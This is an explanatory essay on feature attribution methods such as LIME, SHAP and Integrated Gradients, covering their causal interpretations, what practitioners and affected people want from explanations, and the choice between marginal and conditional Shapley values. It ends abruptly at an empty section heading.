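# Do the causal theories behind feature attribution match what people want from explanations of model behaviour?

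## What is feature attribution, and in what sense is it causal?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. A model here is a function that takes a list of features (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a message, an applicant's income and age) and returns an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a boat or that the applicant will repay a loan. Given a particular input, a feature attribution method scores each feature for its contribution to the output.

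*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu for a patient. "Sneeze" and "headache" receive scores in favour of the prediction, "no fatigue" receives a score against it, and a doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of posts held back from training, but words like "Posting" and "Host" received high scores even though they have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

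Most readers take such a list to mean that these words caused the model's output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee agree in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that explaining a prediction "is fundamentally a causality question". Other researchers deny that the usual scores are causal at all. Much of the disagreement arises because "change the input and see what happens" can describe several different calculations.

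### Baselines, gradients and removal

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of what the features convey. They argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for an object-recognition model and a vector of zeros for a text model. Below, f is the model, x the input to explain and x′ the baseline.

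The simplest score uses no baseline. Practitioners inspect the coefficients of a linear model to find errors, and the gradient extends this idea to nonlinear functions. The partial derivative of f with respect to feature i is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this can mislead with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, which is correct for a tiny change there, but a score based on it implies that x contributed nothing to the rise in output between x = 0 and x = 2.

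Single-feature removal makes the larger change directly, by replacing feature i with its baseline value, leaving the rest of the input alone and recording how far the model's output falls. Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods share this principle but differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results. Psychologists call this reasoning a subtractive counterfactual (removing an event and considering what would have followed), and John Stuart Mill described it in the nineteenth century as the "method of difference".

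LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes many features at once and fits a simple model to the results. It first describes the input in terms a person can follow, for instance as the presence or absence of each word or image patch. It then generates a sample of altered inputs by deleting random subsets of these components, runs f on each, and weights each altered input z by its closeness to the original, π(z). Finally it looks for a linear function g that makes the weighted error

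$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

small while using only a few components. The coefficients of g are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues require only "local fidelity", meaning that g should behave like f near this input, and they admit that even this can fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label.

### Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

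Features often work together, and removing them one at a time can count the same effect twice. Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a payoff among cooperating players, deal with this by averaging. Imagine that all features start out unknown and become known one after another in random order. Each feature receives credit for the change in output at the moment it enters, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all orders. With n features, N for the set of all of them and S for the set already known,

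$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The value function, v, defines what the model outputs when only some features are known. The simplest rule sets v(S) to f applied to an input with the real values for the features in S and baseline values for the rest. Other rules average the output over values for the unknown features drawn from data, and researchers disagree about which distribution to draw them from.

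Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They considered all explanations that add up one term per feature, including LIME's, and proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The terms must sum to the model's output for the input being explained, a missing feature's term must be zero, and a feature's term must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. LIME with its usual weights breaks the first condition, the third, or both. Lundberg and Lee also derived the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values.

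Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs the gradient instead. It moves along the straight line from baseline to input, computes the gradient at every point and accumulates the results:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a sum of 20 to 300 evaluations approximates the integral well enough. Exact Shapley values take far more computation, because the number of orderings grows factorially with the number of features.

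With the gaps filled from a baseline, both methods satisfy completeness:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x)-f(x'),$$

where A_i is the score of feature i. The scores account for the whole difference between the output and the baseline output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". It gives the scores the same unit as the output, which is a real advantage when the output is a quantity such as an insurance premium.

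Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values credit half to each feature, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

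### A product of two features

The methods disagree even on a simple product. Let f(a, b) = a × b, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

Setting a to 0 while b stays at 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the removal score of a is 1, and by symmetry so is that of b. The gradient with respect to a is b, which is 1 at the input. The Shapley value averages the contribution of a over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched from 0 to 1. If a is switched first, the output goes from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 0) = 0, so a contributes 0. If a is switched second, the output goes from f(0, 1) = 0 to f(1, 1) = 1, so a contributes 1, and the average is one half. Integrated Gradients integrates the gradient along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On that line b equals α, so the score of a is the integral of α from 0 to 1, which is also one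 half.

The score LIME gives each feature depends on how it weights the sampled inputs. Its exponential weighting gives an input weight w if one feature is removed and w² if both are. If the sample contains all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally often, each feature's coefficient, which LIME uses as its score, is 1/(1 + w). The score is one half when distant inputs count as much as near ones (w = 1), and it approaches 1 as the neighbourhood narrows (w approaches 0).

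| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum | The "what if" behind the score of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | How fast would the output change if a moved slightly from 1, with b at 1? |
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 2 | How far would the output fall if a were 0, with b still at 1? |
| LIME | ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 | 1 to 2 | How steeply does the best linear imitation of f rise with a, over inputs near this one? |
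| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 | How much would the output rise on average if a switched from 0 to 1, over both orders of entry? |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 | How much of the rise comes through a if both features grow together from 0 to 1? |

All five rows are correct. Someone who wants to know how the output changes when a is removed needs the 1, and someone who wants to divide the whole output among the inputs needs the one half. Switching a between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1 when b is 1 and by 0 when b is 0, so no single switch changes it by one half, although the figure is easily misread that way.

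The baseline matters as much as the method. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), feature a has the same value in the baseline and the input, so both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients assign 0 to a and the full 1 to b. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the general point that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should be instead.

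### Two accounts of causation

Philosophers offer two closely related ways to make "what if" precise. The first treats causes as ways to manipulate their effects. *Causation and manipulability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes them as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this view its standard mathematics. His expression do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x from outside, cutting X off from its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism unchanged.

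*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) uses an espresso machine to explain the difference between seeing a variable's value and setting it. The reading on a working gauge is an excellent guide to the pressure in the boiler, so a low reading is evidence of low pressure. But if someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure doesn't change.

The philosopher James Woodward turned the interventionist idea into a theory of explanation, in which an explanation answers a what-if-things-had-been-different question. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) summarises the theory this way: X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X, under suitable background conditions, would change the distribution of Y. Explanation in this sense has a direction, which correlation lacks. The height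 of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, although one can calculate either from the other.

The second account comes from the philosopher David Lewis and starts from the counterfactual sentence itself. "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true, for Lewis, when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds, that is, the world most like ours apart from A. One event then causes another, roughly, if the second would not have happened without the first. (The rough version fails when two events would each have been enough, a difficulty that Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause tries to resolve.)

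The two accounts agree about the product. An interventionist sets a to 0 and leaves b at 1. A follower of Lewis looks for the closest case in which a is 0, which is most naturally the one where b is still 1. The output would be 0 either way, so a counts as a cause of the output of 1, and by the same reasoning so does b. Neither account alone gives the figure of one half, which requires a further decision about how to divide an effect between causes that were both necessary.

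### Pearl's three levels

Pearl arranges causal questions on three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The first level, association, includes questions such as what seeing a symptom tells us about a disease. The second, intervention, includes questions such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The third, counterfactuals, includes questions such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took. Each level requires more than the one below it, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that the third requires a fully specified causal model, with assumptions about the mechanisms themselves.

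Answering a counterfactual takes more than predicting an intervention because the answer must account for what the aspirin-taker already knows. In a structural causal model, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model omits. To predict the effect of an intervention, we change an equation and let the noise vary as it does in the population. To answer a counterfactual, we first infer the noise in this case from what happened, then change the equation and recompute the outcome with that same noise. Kaddour and colleagues give Pearl's names for these three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

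Some philosophers doubt that the upper two levels are separate. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports an objection of this kind from Tim Maudlin and Pearl's reply that the levels differ strongly in a technical sense. The paper also questions the boundary as Pearl draws it.

The dispute makes no difference for the inputs of a fully known, deterministic model. Such a model has no noise term, so there is nothing to infer in the first of the three steps. Once we hold b at 1, "set a to 0 and run the model" and "what would the output have been had a been 0?" are the same calculation, f(0, 1) = 0. If the model draws random numbers, both runs must use the same draws. The other inputs must also keep their actual values, because setting a while b varies over a population gives an average, which may not match any particular case.

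When the features are quantities in the world, the levels give different answers. Suppose a loan model adds an applicant's income to her savings, both in thousands. Suppose also that savings equal half of income plus a personal amount, reflecting thrift or inheritance, that averages zero across the population and does not depend on income. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25 gets a score of 65. What would her score be if her income were 60?

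- If we change only the number fed to the model, her savings stay at 25 and the score is 85.
- If we intervene on income in the world and average over people, savings rise to 30 and the score is 90.
- If we ask about this applicant, her savings of 25 on an income of 40 reveal a personal amount of 5. She would have had 35, and the score would have been 95.

We need only the model to get the first answer. We also need to know how income affects savings to get the second, and the third requires a further fact about her that no one recorded.

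Janzing and colleagues go a long way towards settling whether attribution is causal by distinguishing the true features of a person or object from the inputs fed to the algorithm. They argue that the inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the true features. But Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that most attribution methods compute associations, which are causal only under rarely stated assumptions about the process behind the data. Sani and colleagues make a similar complaint and add that raw inputs are often at the wrong level of description. A bird classifier's inputs are pixels rather than parts such as beaks, and the classifier may respond to something that merely accompanies curved beaks in photographs.

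Each position is right about a different claim. A removal score computed by running f on an altered input is the exact effect of an intervention on that input. It is more than an association, because the experimenter sets the input and so rules out confounding. But the score doesn't measure what would happen if a person's income or a bird's beak changed. Inferring that from the score requires causal knowledge about the world, which the score doesn't provide.

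### Two uses of the word "counterfactual"

Researchers in causal inference, who estimate the effects of drugs, policies and advertisements, use "counterfactual" differently from researchers in explainable AI. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using the two halves of an if-then sentence whose "if" part is untrue.

In causal inference, researchers start with a cause and look for its effects. For example, they might ask what would have happened to a patient who took a drug and recovered if the patient had not taken it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so researchers usually estimate averages instead, such as the mean difference in outcome between treated and untreated groups, and report them with standard errors.

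In explainable AI, the researcher chooses a counterfactual outcome and looks for an input that would produce it. For example, if a model rejected an applicant, the researcher looks for a changed input that the model would have accepted. The researcher can observe the outcome for any input by running the model on it. The difficulty is choosing among the many inputs that would produce the chosen outcome. Researchers usually choose the one nearest the original input. Formally, for a classifier h and an input x, a counterfactual explanation is an input z that minimises the distance between z and x subject to h(z) ≠ h(x). Often z must also be realistic or attainable.

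Which rejected input is nearest depends on how distance is measured, so the same model can yield different advice. Suppose a classifier accepts when the product a × b exceeds one half, and start again from (1, 1). With straight-line distance, the nearest rejected input lowers both features to about 0.71. If distance is instead the sum of the changes to each feature, the nearest rejected input lowers one feature to 0.5 and leaves the other alone.

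Shmueli and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP, which explain a numerical score rather than a predicted class, do not provide a counterfactual. Covert and colleagues treat feature removal as counterfactual reasoning. They mostly disagree about what "counterfactual" means. SHAP evaluates the model on many altered inputs and reports an average, so it never gives the user an altered input that would have led to another decision. But each of those evaluations is still a counterfactual about the model in the broader sense that goes back to Mill and Lewis.

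The more serious confusion is to treat a counterfactual explanation as a causal prediction about a person's life. Kaddour and colleagues describe a rejected loan applicant who learns that a higher income would help. He changes jobs to get one, which resets his years of employment to zero, and the model rejects him again. The explanation was true of the model, which would have accepted him with a higher income and everything else unchanged, but he had no way to raise his income without losing his years of employment.

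## What do people want from an explanation of a model's behaviour?

The rejected applicant who changed jobs wanted advice on how to get a loan. Other people ask about the same model for different reasons, but they may all receive the same list of scores. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for organising explanation methods, describes a developer who inspects the data or the model's structure, a domain expert who asks whether a prediction agrees with existing knowledge in the field, and an affected person who asks why the outcome occurred or what could change it.

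### Seven goals

Researchers and users give at least seven reasons for wanting explanations, usually in a word or two that leaves a good deal open.

| Goal | What the person wants | What the word leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The true reasons for the model's output | Whether the explanation must reproduce every step of the calculation or only the main reasons |
| Usefulness | Better performance at a task | Which task, and better than with what other help |
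| Robustness | Nearly the same explanation for nearly the same case | Whether this covers a retrained model as well as a slightly different input |
| Recourse | Changes they can make to get a better decision | Which changes are feasible, and whether the model will stay the same in the meantime |
| Debugging | The source of the model's errors | Whether to look in the data, in the features the model uses or in how it combines them |
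| Scientific discovery | Facts about the process that produced the data | Whether the behaviour of one model is evidence of such facts |
| Justified trust | Grounds for relying on the model as far as it deserves | Whether a record of accuracy would be enough |

Some of these goals conflict. Robustness can interfere with recourse, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors need formal documentation, which may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

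Few explainability papers formally define what their explanations should achieve. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined any objective for explanations. At least 45% therefore claimed to test faithfulness without formally defining an objective. These figures are approximate, since the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 language model answers they checked by hand.

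Trust is the most disputed goal. LIME was meant to help users trust a model, but Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviews several arguments that trust doesn't require explanations. London argues that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that we should likewise judge algorithms by their results. Durán and Jongsma hold that we are justified in believing what a reliable process produces, even if we can't inspect it. Robbins argues that explanations are useful only to someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable, and that this person could write those reasons into an ordinary program instead.

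Buijsman replies to Robbins that people can recognise a cat or a competent driver without being able to write down the rules they use. He replies to London that a doctor who cannot explain how aspirin works can still explain why she prescribed it, and that a diagnostic model is comparable to the doctor rather than the drug. The second reply is weaker because, as Buijsman allows, we may trust the doctor for her record rather than her reasons. If a good record is enough, scores add to justified trust mainly where the record is missing or no longer applies, such as when a hospital starts using a model on a new group of patients.

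### What practitioners and affected people ask for

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could name several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in the data, twenty to increase trust, eighteen to debug a model and three to comply with regulations. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, in 16 versions. Eighteen said they chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten mentioned rigorous research behind it.

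Fifteen of the 34 participants checked their explanations against expert knowledge. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, since an explanation can agree with experts even when the model works differently. Eight either assumed faithfulness or did not test it. Still, 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, though people with good experiences may have been more willing to take part.

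Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists in language-processing systems, ten from industry and five from universities. They disagreed about what "explainability" means. Their main requirements for a useful explanation were that it be faithful and simple, which are hard to meet together because the full reasons for a large model's output are rarely simple. Of those interviewed, 73% reported low satisfaction with the methods they used. The sample is too small to generalise from.

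Domain experts often want to know about the data before they ask about the model. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) reviewed earlier studies and found that people want to understand the input data as well as the model's behaviour. One of those studies stressed the importance of how well the inputs were measured. A score for blood pressure is little help to a doctor who doesn't know when or how someone took the reading.

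*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what affected people want. In 2022, 698 adults in the United States each read one scenario, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six styles of explanation. Overall, participants preferred a complete account of the causes on every measure, including usefulness and trust. But in the loan scenario they preferred to hear what would have led to approval, or how they differed from someone who had been approved. In written comments, 135 participants judged explanations by whether they mentioned particular features, and often favoured the features they already thought important ("income matters"). The rankings measure preferences in imagined cases, so they don't show which explanation would have helped participants get a loan.

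Explanations also have a legal purpose. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect of explanations under the European Union's data protection law, considered whether an explanation would help a person act on a decision and exercise their rights. An applicant who wants to contest a bank's refusal needs to know whether the bank used a wrong or forbidden reason, while one who wants recourse needs to know what to do next, even if the refusal was correct.

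### Miller's four findings

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, on how people explain things to one another. He concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected, causal rather than statistical, and social.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. The baseline of an attribution method also provides a contrast, but it is an alternative input rather than an alternative outcome.

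The difference can change which feature comes first. In Miller's example of a system that classifies arthropods, flies and beetles both have six legs, but flies have five eyes and beetles have two. Suppose that, for a picture of a fly, the legs add 3 points to the "fly" score and the eyes add 2, while for the "beetle" score the legs add 3 and the eyes subtract 2. The legs come first in the list for "fly". Someone who asks "why a fly rather than a beetle?" needs the difference between the two lists, which is 0 for the legs and 4 for the eyes. With Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, subtracting one list from the other gives the exact attributions for the difference in scores if both lists use the same baseline, but someone still has to specify the foil, which here is "beetle".

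Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber make an exception for questions asked out of curiosity, when people want to know how a fact fits into the world. Participants in the ranking study by Ahn and colleagues mostly preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, which also counts against a general rule. Contrast seems to matter most when people expected or hoped for a different outcome, as with a refused loan.

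The second finding is that people select one or two causes from many. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen in the atmosphere, but people cite the faulty seals, because oxygen is present at every launch. We can model the explosion as the product of oxygen and faulty seals, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. As with the product a × b, the Shapley values depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an ordinary launch, with oxygen and sound seals, they reproduce people's choice, giving 0 to oxygen and 1 to the faulty seals.

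People also select causes by whether someone chose or could have controlled them, not only by how abnormal they were. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife dying. Several things had delayed him, including heavy traffic and his own decision to stop at a bar. Asked to change one event, participants overwhelmingly chose the decision. Standard scores don't reflect whether a feature was a choice or whether anyone could have controlled it. Short explanations can also disappoint people. In a study of song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, participants liked accurate but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification.

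Miller's third finding is that people want causes rather than statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. A removal score is more informative than such a statistic because it measures how changing a particular input affects a particular output. But it doesn't explain why the input has that effect. Buijsman gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a shovel in a photograph. The algorithm may have responded to the colour, the shape or some more complicated combination, though people naturally conclude that it recognised a shovel.

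Finally, explanations are social. A person explaining something takes account of what the listener already knows. In Miller's imagined dialogue, a user first asks why the system labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, then how it counted the legs, then how it knows that spiders have eight of them. The answers refer in turn to the image, the counting procedure and the training data. At most, a list of scores can help answer the first question. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an interview study built around four questions, each about something different that users may expect to learn from an explanation. None of the three explanations in the study could correctly answer all four. Some people would rather ask a person. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues which found that access to developers and trusted practitioners was valuable.

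For these reasons, Miller distinguishes explaining an event from finding its causes, which he calls causal attribution. A person may be able to build an explanation from a list of causes, but Miller doubts that most lay users could.

### Causal and social attribution

Users may also draw false conclusions from a true list of causes. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), describe this problem using two terms from social science. Causal attribution identifies the chain of causes that led to a decision. Social attribution is the intention or reasoning people read into that chain, as when we say someone drank water because she was thirsty. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as accurate causal attribution and argue that a faithful explanation can still fail as social attribution.

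Their main example is a text classifier made of two parts. The selector highlights some of the words, and the predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlight faithful, since the predictor provably had no other input. Suppose the classifier is given the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", and the selector has learned to associate "Iran" strongly with negative reviews. Suppose also that the selector was trained to highlight the words that people highlight, and that people avoid citing a country as a reason. It may then highlight "disappointed" because the review mentions Iran, and the predictor returns "negative". If "Iran" had been "Hawaii", the result would have been "positive". A reader who sees the highlight will conclude that the model mistook mild disappointment for a bad review,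 and won't suspect that the country affected the result.

The highlight can also carry information in a form that no reader would look for, such as its position in the text. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training another model to guess the classifier's decision from the pattern of highlighted positions alone. On a collection of news stories, this model was right 35% to 42% of the time for three kinds of classifier, compared with 25% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the pattern, only that the usual definition of faithfulness doesn't rule it out.

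Both are cases of social misalignment, in which an explanation conveys a different kind of information than people expect. Making explanations more plausible would not help, since "disappointed" is already a plausible reason. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unethical to pursue plausibility, because doing so rewards persuading users that a decision is right even when it is wrong. They propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first classifies the whole text, the selector then picks out some words, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. Users can then safely read the highlight as evidence that supports the decision, but not as a full list of what influenced it.

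Lists of scores carry the same risk. A score of −10 for income compares an applicant's income with a baseline she may never have seen, but she could conclude that the bank considers her income too low for a loan. Experiments are needed to find out which way people read such scores. Jacovi and Goldberg arrived at their list of likely expectations by argument, and they accept that expectations vary with the task and the user.

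### One model, a training procedure or a task

Researchers often fail to specify what an explanation should be faithful to. They may want to explain one trained model with fixed weights, the models that a training procedure tends to produce from a dataset, or the task itself, meaning how well the outcome can be predicted from the features.

Take the question "Does postcode matter for predicting whether people repay their loans?" Suppose that, in the bank's data, income and postcode each predict repayment perfectly.

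- The model the bank uses relies on income alone, and changing the postcode never changes its output. For this model, postcode does not matter.
- The bank retrains the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 40 of the resulting models use postcode. For the training procedure, postcode matters in 40% of runs.
- Postcode on its own is enough to predict repayment perfectly, although a model that has income can do without it. For the task, postcode matters because it carries all the information needed.

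A rejected applicant needs the first answer, because only that model rejected her. A developer who plans to retrain the model next month needs the second, and a social scientist who studies debt needs the third. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) similarly distinguishes explaining the decisions of deployed systems from using models in the laboratory to study natural phenomena, and holds that the laboratory use requires robust and consistent explanations. This makes sense, since a scientific finding should remain true after the model is retrained, while an applicant's explanation can be correct even if it would be wrong for next month's model.

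In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, understanding patterns in data was one of the two most common goals. This goal concerns the task or the world behind it, whereas LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, as usually applied, score the inputs of one trained model. Users therefore need a further argument, which the scores don't provide, to draw conclusions about the data from the model.

### Can a false explanation be good enough?

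The practitioners who wanted explanations to be both faithful and simple may be asking for something impossible. A simple account of a complicated model must leave things out or distort them, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that such explanations "must be wrong". Sullivan replies that science routinely explains with deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations. The ideal gas law assumes that the particles of a gas don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this has almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. By leaving the interactions out, the law shows that they don't matter, which a more accurate equation would obscure.

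Other simplifications mislead. In 2021 the Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The 5-kilometre limit reduced computation, but it also shifted blame from highways to farms, and the institute later removed it.

To distinguish idealisation from deception, Sullivan adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's criterion that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. She adds that the simplification must suit the explanation's purpose and pass a test of whether it has kept the features that do make a difference, and that users must understand its limits.

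She considers several possible tests. One requires the simplified model to give the same output as the original for every input. This is not enough for someone who wants the model's reasons, because two models can agree on every output and reach those outputs in different ways. A second test, elimination, requires the original model's decision to stay the same when any combination of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant is removed from the input. A weaker version of either test need only hold with a certain probability, which may be enough for debugging but not for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision.

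Familiar methods can fail the elimination test even on simple functions, if we take a score of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant. One example is a model that returns 1 if at least one of two features is 1, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both have a removal score of 0, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Shapley values avoid this error by giving each feature a score of one half. However, they fail for a model that returns 1 when exactly one feature is 1. Each feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both Shapley values are 0, although removing either feature from (1, 1) would change the output from 0 to 1.

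Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fall short as idealisations. She cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. She also cites Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers whose LIME and SHAP explanations hid the most important feature. Because they designed these classifiers to deceive, their results show that the methods can fail but don't measure how often they fail on ordinary models. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly.

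Sullivan's requirement that users understand the limits of a simplification is especially hard to meet outside science. Physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressure, but a loan applicant who receives LIME scores usually does not know how far from her own case the linear approximation holds. Scores that help a developer could therefore mislead her.

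## Should an attribution describe only the model, or also the world behind its data?

In the postcode example, a feature attribution method could reasonably give postcode a score of zero, because the bank's model relied on income alone. It could also reasonably give a positive score, because anyone who knows an applicant's postcode can work out what the model will return. With Shapley values, which score postcode gets depends on the value function, the rule for what the model outputs when we know only some of the features.

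### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

The two most common value functions both average the model's output over possible values of the unknown features. They differ in where those values come from. Let x_S be the known values and X_S̄ the unknown features. The marginal value function,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],$$

draws the unknown features from the whole dataset, without regard to the known values. The conditional value function,

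$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big],$$

draws them only from cases that share the known values. Suppose we know that an applicant earns 40,000 and need values for her savings. The marginal rule uses the savings of applicants at every income, while the conditional rule uses only the savings of applicants who also earn 40,000. If income and savings were independent, the two rules would give the same result.

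Researchers still disagree about which rule is standard. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function but calculated it with the marginal one, as an approximation that is much easier to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), from the same month, notes that the most commonly used software packages use the marginal form. Many papers add to the confusion by calling the marginal form "interventional" and the conditional form "observational".

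### The model's inputs as causes

Janzing and colleagues argue that the quantity Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation is the right one. They start from the difference between seeing a variable's value and setting it. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ affect an outcome Y and share a hidden common cause, we also learn something about X₂ and X₃ when we see the value of X₁. Setting X₁ does not change the joint distribution of X₂ and X₃, so any resulting change in Y is due to X₁ alone.

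The same reasoning applies to a model's inputs. None of them causes another, since each is only a number that someone passes to the program. Setting the inputs in S therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

Their main example is a simple version of the postcode case. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The two features are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the two scores must add up to the difference, ½.

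| Known features | Marginal value function | Conditional value function |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal rule, learning x₂ never changes the expected output, so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores ½. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature we learn first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each scores ¼.

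Janzing and colleagues consider it a serious fault that x₂ gets a positive score when the model ignores it. The score still obeys one of the rules that define Shapley values, which is that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing. That rule applies to the value function rather than to the model, and x₂ does contribute to the conditional value function. But someone who reads the scores as an account of the model will wrongly conclude that it uses x₂.

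They support the argument with experiments on linear models, taking the correct score for a feature to be its coefficient multiplied by the distance of its value from the mean. Marginal scores were closer to this standard than conditional ones, on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. However, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives exactly this product as the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, whether or not the features are correlated. Using it as the standard therefore presupposes that the marginal rule is correct, so the case for that rule rests on the causal argument.

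### What conditional scores reveal

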